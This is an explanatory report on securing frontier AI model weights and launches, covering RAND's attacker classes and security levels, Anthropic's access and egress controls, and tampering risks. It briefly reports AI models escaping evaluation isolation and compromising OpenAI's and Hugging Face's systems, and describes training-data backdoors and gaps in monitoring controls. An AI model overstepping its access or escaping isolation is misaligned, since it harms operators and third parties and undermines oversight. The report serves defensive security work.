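# Security for frontier AI model launches: protecting weights, infrastructure and launch events

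## What is at stake in a frontier model launch

Security for frontier model launches means protecting the most capable AI models from theft, tampering and disruption while their developers train, test, release and serve them. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best models of its day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and many people and machines handle a model before the public can use it. Most of the protective methods come from ordinary information security, but frontier models are unusual because nearly all of a developer's spending on a model goes into producing a set of files that can be copied.

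### What a model physically is

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. The model weights are the numerical strengths of the connections between these units. As the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes, when the network makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The main training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

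The weights are stored on disk as very large files of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, put the frontier models of that time in the terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Most later work on the subject starts from this report. The size of the files helps the defender a little, since a terabyte takes time to move across a network and a watchful operator can notice the transfer.

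The files cannot stay in a vault, however. To answer a question, an operator has to load the weights into the memory of accelerators, usually several at once for a large model, and a popular service runs many such copies in parallel. Every copy needs guarding, and encrypting the files on disk does nothing for the copy that is running. Experts in the field take this seriously. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Hardware protection for weights, data and code during use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. (Some of the authors work for firms that stand to gain from parts of the agenda, as they disclose.)

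Developers often keep model weights on machines owned by other companies. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic's Claude models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, an arrangement criticised in a disputed forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Some developers have stored weights less securely. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some still kept them on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the practice was likely to become less common.

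OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or applications to end users. OpenAI wants governments to require each of them to secure the systems it controls.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

Information security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people with no right to them, integrity means keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping a service running when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these aims to AI and gives an example of each kind of failure.

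One example of theft is an intruder stealing a model's weights. Security specialists call moving protected data out of a secure system without permission exfiltration. The owner still has the original, and SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced intruder can copy the file and leave without altering it, so the owner may never find out. An example of tampering is a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave normally until some trigger appears and then, for instance, write insecure code. An example of disruption is a denial-of-service attack that interrupts an AI data centre.

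Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets less attention than outages or theft of weights. Companies work hard to prevent outages because an outage costs them revenue at once. RAND published a framework for protecting weights from theft in 2024, but nothing comparable exists for tampering. A corrupted model is also hard to recognise, because nobody wrote down its behaviour and there is no line of code for a reviewer to flag. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the experiment suggests a risk to them but doesn't measure how exposed they are.

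Besides weights, developers hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of theft. Someone who steals a weight file has a working model immediately, while someone who steals an insight still has to train a model but can use the idea in every one they train from then on, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it went on to build.

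Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

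Source code records many of these insights. Developers never had exclusive control of much of their training data, because they scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Tampering with that data is arguably a greater worry than theft.

Staff belong on the list too. They have know-how and hold the credentials that give access to everything else, and an attacker may deceive, bribe or threaten them. The last item is unreleased information, such as a model's name, launch date, price and test results. A leaked launch date is mostly a commercial nuisance, but a leak becomes a security problem when it describes a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed.

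### From training run to public product

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Finer divisions are more useful for security, because who has some kind of access to the model changes several times before and after the announcement.

During training, few people are involved, but some already work outside the developer. Research engineers and infrastructure staff work with the model directly, a cloud company may run the building and the machines, and outside workers label some of the data. The data, the training code, the insights in that code and the unfinished weights are all exposed. Tampering at this stage is especially serious because it affects everyone who later uses or builds on the model.

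Employees then start using the model. This internal deployment can begin long before a release and need not lead to one. Anthropic told Axios in August 2026 that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A company's most valuable weights may therefore belong to a model that no customer has used, and a security plan that began with the announcement would not cover them.

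Internal use also puts the company's own systems within the model's reach. OpenAI reported in its October 2026 policy paper that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, run with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The model itself is therefore a possible cause of a breach at this stage. A year earlier, Thiergart had urged developers to treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat.

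Outside testers, such as government institutes and specialist firms, learn what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards fail, so their own computers and accounts hold material that a thief would want. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, maps the risks of this access but recommends that security concerns should not impede evaluations that matter for safety. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British government's testing body would not get to test new models from the two companies. Whatever the companies' reasons, turning a tester away removes a possible source of leaks but also an independent check on the model.

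In a partner preview, selected customers try the model so that their products are ready at launch. Engineers at those firms learn its name, its abilities and roughly when it will be released, and anyone who steals a partner's account could use the model early. A cloud partner that will host the model has to receive the weights, which is a much greater security risk than giving partners accounts.

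Every potential attacker can learn from the announcement that the model exists and how good it is, though nobody gains new technical access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published benchmark results.

Public access lets anyone who can open an account send the model requests. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels, from using the model in a single app, to sending it requests from other software through a programming interface (API), to downloading the full weights. With a closed model, users can't download the weights, which stay on the operator's servers. But those servers now take traffic from strangers, and the operator probably runs more of them, in more places. A competitor can also collect the model's answers to train a model of its own, a practice called distillation.

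In the first weeks after launch, other businesses build the model into their products, and user conversations accumulate, which are also confidential data. Availability matters more with each new customer. Meanwhile, the developer corrects problems that testing missed. Each correction changes the weights or the software around them, and someone has to verify that the change is what the developer intended.

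### Why a stolen copy is worse than a misused product

People can misuse a model without stealing anything, by asking the official product for help with a crime. The developer can respond by filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns, closing accounts and correcting a flaw for all users at once. If the misuse is serious enough, it can withdraw the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, which are separate software on the developer's servers. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but as Thiergart explains, whoever holds the weights can remove that safety training. The developer cannot see what the copy is doing or recall it. Bengio and colleagues compare the theft to the deliberate publication of weights, except that the thief may have one of the most capable models in existence and none of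 the reputational, legal or commercial reasons for care that restrain a legitimate company.

RAND judged in 2024 that a thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and put the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That figure is old and describes the cost of a single answer. Running thousands of copies at once would still require many accelerators, so a theft would probably be worth most to a state or a large company that already had them.

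Model capabilities have also changed since then. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but someone who stole the weights would have no reason to keep those safeguards in place.

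One can object that the lead being protected is short, so a thief would gain only months before an equivalent model was free. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers cited in CBS News' October 2026 *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* link China's embrace of such models to a narrowing gap with the United States.

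Thiergart answers that sabotage is more attractive when rivals are nearly equal, because either can win by slowing the other down. This argument depends on a forecast that AI will soon speed up AI research so much that a brief setback could be permanent. A simpler reply is that the months in question are those around the launch, when the closed model is furthest ahead and defenders elsewhere have had the least time to fix the flaws it can exploit. The objection still weakens the case for spending heavily to guard an old model.

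RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. The rest of this report therefore covers models whose developers keep the weights closed.

### From the 2023 statements to the present

Public commitments to protect weights date from 2023, when one of Meta's language models leaked online. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* that frontier models needed security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main proposal was two-party control. Nobody would have standing access to the most sensitive systems, and anyone who needed it would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

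Anthropic also called for the use of two existing standards for secure software development, which together would let an inspector trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. It wanted governments to treat AI developers somewhat like critical infrastructure, and suggested that public procurement rules could make the standards binding in practice. Anthropic said it was still implementing these measures, so the document is partly a statement of intent.

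Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both require stronger protections for models whose abilities pose greater dangers. RAND published an interim study in 2023 and, after interviews with 32 experts, the full study in 2024. Its five-level scale of defences gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time. Anthropic said the standard and its companion deployment rules were meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect the weights from theft.

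By then legislators had begun to take an interest. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Commitments that companies had made voluntarily in 2023 were becoming matters a regulator could ask about. Security practice has changed more slowly. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* account of security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three of five.

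## How attackers and defences are ranked

A rating such as "level three of five" refers to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). The report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and sets out what a developer would need to stop each class from stealing a model's weights. It calls the attacker classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and the matching defences security levels (SL1 to SL5).

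People who work on AI security now use these numbers as shorthand. Thiergart used them in the talk on data centres, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after the top level.

### Five classes of attacker

Each class has a rough ceiling on people, time and money, and includes everything that the classes below it can do.

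| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
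| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

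The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A capable criminal group's operation is OC3 when the group makes a serious effort against one company, and OC2 when it attacks any vulnerable target it finds. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A developer deciding what to prepare for therefore has to guess how badly a state wants its weights, as well as how good that state's hackers are.

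OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, who are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who misuse it or are made to. The two groups have little in common, but RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The budgets are also easy to misread because they leave out what the attacker already owns. Nevo and colleagues caution against measuring a system's security by the price of breaking in. A state that has already paid to develop a tool can reuse it for much less than it cost to build.

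### Where the estimates come from

The classes and levels rest largely on expert opinion. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The company staff knew how developers handle weights in practice, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the report recommended, which may have influenced their views where the experts disagreed about cost.

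The researchers used these interviews and academic, commercial, government and press sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real case where it succeeded, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though mostly against targets other than AI models.

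The vectors fall into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary digital security:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether

The experts mostly agreed about these categories. They disagreed much more about nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence, which covers pressure on people, such as bribery and extortion. Most experts agreed that the uncertainty was large for the ninth category, attacks specific to AI.

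The report scores every attacker class from 1 to 5 on each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. For candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own person hired by the target, OC1, OC2 and OC3 score 1, OC4 scores 3 and OC5 scores 5. A crime syndicate (OC3) would thus have at most a one-in-five chance, a standard state operation (OC4) would have about an even chance, and a top-priority operation (OC5) would probably succeed.

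These percentages apply to an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so they don't estimate the danger to a well-defended developer. "Success" means that the attacker gets closer to the weights, perhaps with several obstacles still to overcome. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to run the risk, so a low score may indicate caution more than inability. Each score describes a single attempt. If five independent operations each had a 20 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about two times in three.

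Even so, scores differ widely between the classes. Amateurs score no higher than 3 on any vector, whereas OC5 operations get the maximum on 20 of the 38. Nine vectors have the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for at least one of the state classes. (The figure is eight in the report's text and "about a dozen" in its summary, but the table has nine.) A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defences against these nine vectors.

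The researchers assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it addresses. Under this rule, a company needs specific protection against planted job candidates from SL4 upwards. The researchers then revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment, so readers cannot recompute the levels from the table alone.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers describe the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion instead of a true average. Views converged for OC1 to OC3 but diverged for OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for a frontier developer. The researchers suspect that the scores, if wrong, underestimate the threat, because many of their national security interviewees said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

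The scores are also from 2024. They put an amateur's chance of finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the defender, at 20 per cent at most. At least one frontier model can now find such flaws with little human direction. An amateur with a comparable model without safeguards would still count as OC1 (one person with a few days and $1,000), but would probably do much better than the OC1 scores. The lower security levels may therefore be too weak to stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

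### What each level adds

To reach a level, an organisation implements that level's measures and all those from the levels below it. RAND (2024) describes a benchmark system for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimates are needed.

Much of SL1 comes with a modern cloud provider and ordinary commercial security products, and the security team may be one person. The organisation encrypts the weights, gives access only to the groups of staff who need it, requires a second proof of identity at login and installs most updates within two weeks.

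SL2 is mostly the same kind of work done thoroughly. The weights stay on servers, so the laptop storage that Thiergart described would fall short. Staff log in with physical security keys, and the system records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. An accredited outside firm tries to break in, and a qualified team is on call day and night. None of this is meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

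At SL3 the defender must assume that the attacker has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee, or knows the system better than the people who built it. Even authorised staff must work with the weights through an interface that makes copying hard, on an isolated network, or under an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a secure environment. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code under such a limit, at most 50 work on the isolated network, and at most 20 copy the weights. A second person must approve changes to sensitive code (two-party authorisation). Outside testers receive employee credentials and the source code so they can act as a dishonest employee would.

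The next two levels are much more demanding, as some of RAND's suggested figures and rules show.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data allowed out | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for people running their own code | About 5% a year over all connections together | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Software | A list of everything installed | Only approved programs can run | Written in-house or from an extremely reliable source |
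| Getting to the machines | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints | No one or two people can enter without further approval | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
| Security staff | At least two dozen, or 5% of headcount if that is more | About 100, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers | Also a dedicated team searching for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

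The SL4 limit on outgoing data covers every connection, while the SL3 limit, which looks stricter, applies to only one of the permitted ways of working. A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if any layer fails.

Much of the protection at SL3 is software running on ordinary computers. A state may hold many zero-days, any of which could defeat such software, so at SL4 the defender moves the most important protections into hardware. The weights go into a physically separate setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre. Its cables cannot carry much data out, and requests reach it through specialised hardware that can do very little else. Confidential computing, a hardware protection, keeps the weights encrypted or isolated from the host machine while they are being processed.

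These measures would change how a company works. Allowlisting lets only approved software run, and RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to secure or replace the tools its researchers use every day. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the required isolation, which would be a problem for companies that rent their data centres. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to spot a malicious one. The security team could veto even commercially important product decisions.

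SL4 still allows heavily restricted connections to the outside. SL5 requires an air gap during training and most research, which means the weights stay on a network with no connection to any outside network. A public model can't work like that, because it has to answer requests from the internet. For this case, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that holds the weights, answers requests and allows limited further training, but has no function for releasing the weights. It would resemble the hardware security modules that organisations use to guard cryptographic keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024 and listed several unsolved design questions, including how the weights would move between accelerators during training.

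The rules for people become equally strict. If someone loses a key to the weights, the data cannot be recovered, because a recovery procedure would give an attacker another way in. If the service fails and the only quick repair is to connect an outside device to the isolated network, the service stays down. Senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material get physical protection and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten or blackmail.

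### The limits of a rating

RAND worded the levels cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading institutions. An SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, so attackers might still steal the weights from a system that fully meets SL5.

A security level also depends on the easiest way in. Strong protection against hackers does not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and one forgotten copy on a badly guarded server exposes them even if every other copy is well protected. An organisation with SL4 network security and SL2 staff screening is therefore at SL2 at best. RAND considered five settings in which a developer or partner may hold weights: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an API and installation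 at another organisation. Anyone who quotes a single level for a company should say which of these settings it covers.

The scale also covers only theft, and mostly assumes the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use state power against it would be much harder to protect than the levels imply.

The experts also disagreed about whether the benchmarks would achieve their aims. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above those levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Some considered egress limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They agreed on the value of confidential computing and sound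 basic infrastructure.

### Following a policy and being secure

Some security practitioners distrust all schemes of this kind. They object that documents defining levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy. A company could enforce its policy perfectly and still lose its weights, because nobody can be sure the policy is right. An organisation that learns that only complete isolation will give it the assurance it wants may also decide that isolation is too expensive, build something weaker and call it equivalent. Organisations are more tempted to do this at higher levels.

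RAND concedes much of this. It says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and warns that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs. Some of its measures also guard against compliance that exists only on paper. From SL3 upwards, they include testing by well-funded outside attackers, who are free to look for whatever the policy missed. At SL4, a program inside the protected setup continually tries to send data out, and a team of people tries to do the same by hand. Wherever possible, RAND wants software to enforce the rules so that they don't depend on people remembering them.

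I think this answer works for the framework as written, but less well for the way people use it. The tests are themselves items on the list, and a company can meet that requirement by hiring a mediocre team, so someone independent has to check. A later RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards found that such a regime needs capable institutions, verification and enforcement as well as written requirements.

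There is still a case for levels. RAND points out that without a common scale, organisations can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires, and outsiders cannot compare them. The benchmarks also help identify weak security, since a company that consistently falls short of the SL3 measures and has nothing equivalent in their place is probably vulnerable to OC3 attackers. They are less reliable as proof of strong security, because a company with every measure may still have a gap that nobody thought to list.

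### How long the top level would take

In 2024 RAND thought that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they gave them priority. These included keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and starting insider-threat programmes. RAND judged that nobody could yet meet SL5 by protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It said that developing and deploying the necessary measures might take five years, but gave this figure only as an example and published no schedule to support it. Five years would mean 2029 if the work had begun at once, and RAND doubted that it would begin without outside pressure.

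RAND expected that companies would probably need help from the national security community, partly for practical reasons. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about what rival agencies can do, so they can better judge which hardware suppliers to trust and whether a tamper-proof case is good enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo adds that the US government has not shared some of its anti-tamper technology, and that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques. The essay estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

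Nevo also doubts that companies would pay for SL5 even if they could build it. A developer bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for instance, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security will also fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo proposes that the government develop the tools now and leave open whether anyone has to use them, so that the country could raise its defences quickly if a model turned out to need them.

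This is a reasonable argument for public money, but it doesn't show that government agencies would keep the weights safe. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

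## Technical protection of model weights

RAND's benchmarks describe what a developer should do to protect its weights, and Anthropic has published several accounts of what it does. The most detailed is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which appeared with Claude Opus 4 and describes a selection from more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls. The August edition lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

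Anthropic built its defences around six routes to the weights. The first four are ways in: employees' devices, suppliers and outside software, the company's buildings, and its cloud systems. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains wider permissions, and the sixth is exfiltration of the weights. The company aims to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not states that target it specifically.

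Suppose an engineer needs to work directly with the weights of an unreleased model. Anthropic's lists don't give the order in which the engineer would face the checks, so the sequence here is only illustrative.

### Signing in

An engineer signs in with a password and a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. The website sends the key a random challenge, which the key signs only for the web address where the engineer registered it. A fake login page has a different address, so an engineer who is fooled by one may reveal the password, but the attacker still won't get the signature needed to sign in.

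After a successful login, the website stores a token in the browser so that the employee doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Anyone who steals the token can act as the employee without having the key. Three more of the ten controls limit what a thief can do with it:

- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.
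- Operations on sensitive resources fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

Anthropic says the last control is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. These checks are much weaker against an attacker who is already inside. An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop already has an approved device in an approved place, and automated software can do a lot in an hour.

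Employee laptops need protection. Anthropic uses allowlisting on employee devices, which lets only approved programs run and so can stop malware however it got there. A second program watches each device for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says only that the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker may still be able to take over an approved program through a flaw in it. Many of the tools engineers use are also designed to run new code, so approving a tool gives little assurance about the code it runs.

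Anthropic's allowlisting is also narrower than RAND's. RAND would apply it at SL4 to the systems that hold the weights, while Anthropic describes it for employees' devices, which run more ordinary software and are easier to restrict.

### A second person's approval

An engineer who has signed in still needs separate permission to access the weights. When Anthropic proposed two-party control in 2023, part of the system was still planned, but by May 2025 the company described an automated version. The engineer authenticates with a physical key, gives a written reason for needing the weights and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

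The main benefit of giving nobody permanent access to the weights is that an attacker who takes over one account still can't reach them. Monitoring is also easier, because the security team has only a small number of approved sessions to watch, each with a stated purpose, and any access outside them is suspicious.

Two-party authorisation depends on the second person's judgement. A colleague who gets many routine requests may approve them without much thought, and the reason given for a request may be plausible but false. Once the session begins, the approver doesn't necessarily see what the engineer does. Two employees could also collude.

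Anthropic classes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, as a potential "sophisticated insider", and it does not promise that its ASL-3 standard will stop such people. Two-party authorisation makes theft by the engineer in this example harder, but the engineer is outside the standard's scope, which covers outsiders using a stolen account and employees who have no route to the weights.

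Software also needs access to model weights. A service open to the public has to load them whenever a new machine starts, including at night, so people can't approve every load by hand. The automated systems that load the weights hold their own permissions, which the developer has to guard with controls other than manual approval.

### Guarding the code behind the checks

All of these checks are software, so an attacker who can't pass them may try to change them. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes and gives named teams responsibility for critical parts. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature, which ties it to an author's key but doesn't show that the change is harmless or that the author's machine hadn't been compromised.

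Anthropic also scans the outside software it builds on for known problems, verifies packages and uses signatures to confirm that the finished program came from the expected source code. These checks address attacks through suppliers, in which the victim installs the attacker's code as part of a normal update. They are less useful when the supplier has approved and signed a malicious version.

At Anthropic, people review code before it enters shared codebases. In its risk document on Claude Mythos Preview, the company says that this review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for security flaws and for differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. It can read far more code than people can, but it is made by the same company whose weights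 it helps to protect, and any blind spot it has affects its review of every change.

### Separate networks and approved storage

Once approved, the engineer enters a part of the network that Anthropic keeps separate from less sensitive systems. This is an example of network segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. An intruder who breaks into an office tool, for example, should then be unable to move from there to the machines holding the weights.

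Keeping machines separate on a network depends on many settings, and a single wrong one can open a path between them. Anthropic therefore runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code. If two machines are not supposed to send traffic to each other, a test checks that they can't. The tests cover only the rules that someone thought to write down, so they don't check connections that nobody considered.

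A network barrier can be missing while the people relying on it believe it is there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. An outside evaluation environment had been set up wrongly, which let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The environment did not store weights, so the cases don't show that anyone could have stolen them.

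Storage restrictions guard against carelessness, such as an engineer in a hurry saving a copy of the weights somewhere convenient and forgetting about it. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, so employees don't have to remember the rule. But the block applies only to storage that the policy governs, and an administrator who can edit the policy can remove it. It also doesn't protect the copies in accelerator memory, which the service needs to run.

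### Egress limits

The controls described so far are meant to keep an attacker from reaching or copying the weights. If those controls fail, an egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave the network, can still help because the weight files are large.

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", which is far larger than most company secrets, such as passwords, emails and designs. Those can be sent out quickly among ordinary traffic. Transferring a full set of weights would stand out, provided that the protected environment normally sends out much less data.

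The developer limits how fast data can leave this environment. If a thief tries to copy the weights at full speed, the transfer hits the limit and the unusual traffic alerts the security team, which can block it. A thief who stays under the limit has to keep the transfer going undetected for a long time. During that time, the security team may review the logs, replace the stolen credentials or fix the flaw that let the intruder in, and the model loses value as it ages. A partial copy is of little use because the network needs all its layers to produce an answer.

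Anthropic does not give a figure for its cap in either list. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that can leave through all connections combined to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. A thief who used the entire allowance would still need about 20 years to copy all the weights. The limit has to apply to the combined total because otherwise each new connection would increase the amount that could leave.

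Research on compression has weakened this margin, since a smaller version of a model takes less time to transfer.

Anthropic's own controls fell short of this ideal when it introduced them. In May 2025 it called them "preliminary" and experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. In February 2026 it was still cautious, saying that the limits make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

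### What a cap costs

A low cap interferes with normal work. A developer has to send new models to the data centres that will serve them. It may also need to move saved versions of a partly trained model between sites, make backups and send large datasets to partners. Someone has to identify each of these transfers in advance and decide whether to allow it.

When it announced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that limiting outbound data had also forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company that has never mapped these data flows would have trouble distinguishing theft from routine transfers such as backups.

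The transfers that an egress limit allows remain a weakness. Any exception large enough for a legitimate copy of the weights is also large enough for a stolen one, so exceptions need close supervision. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, referring to its controls in general. The problem is especially serious for egress limits because a single generous exception can defeat the limit.

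Outbound data is harder to cap on a public service than on a research network. Each answer is tiny compared with the weights, but answers to millions of people add up, and the total changes from day to day. The operator can set separate limits for separate systems and check that what leaves the serving machines looks like answers, but stolen data is still easier to miss in a busy service's traffic. This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about egress limits. The case for these limits is strongest on a closed research network, where little data needs to leave.

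Egress limits also protect only against the theft of large files over a network. They don't help if someone carries a disk out of a building, and they do little to protect algorithmic insights, some of which could leak in a phone call. They don't prevent tampering either, because that requires sending data in. Anthropic regards the limits partly as practice for keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it may eventually have to do.

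### Logs and alarms

Anthropic collects security records from across its systems in one place, where software checks them for unusual patterns and raises alerts. It also monitors its networks for intrusions and sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so any contact with one is worth investigating.

Alarms don't stop a theft unless someone responds in time, so they depend on the other controls. An egress limit gives the security team more time to respond, and two-party authorisation leaves less normal activity for an attacker to hide in.

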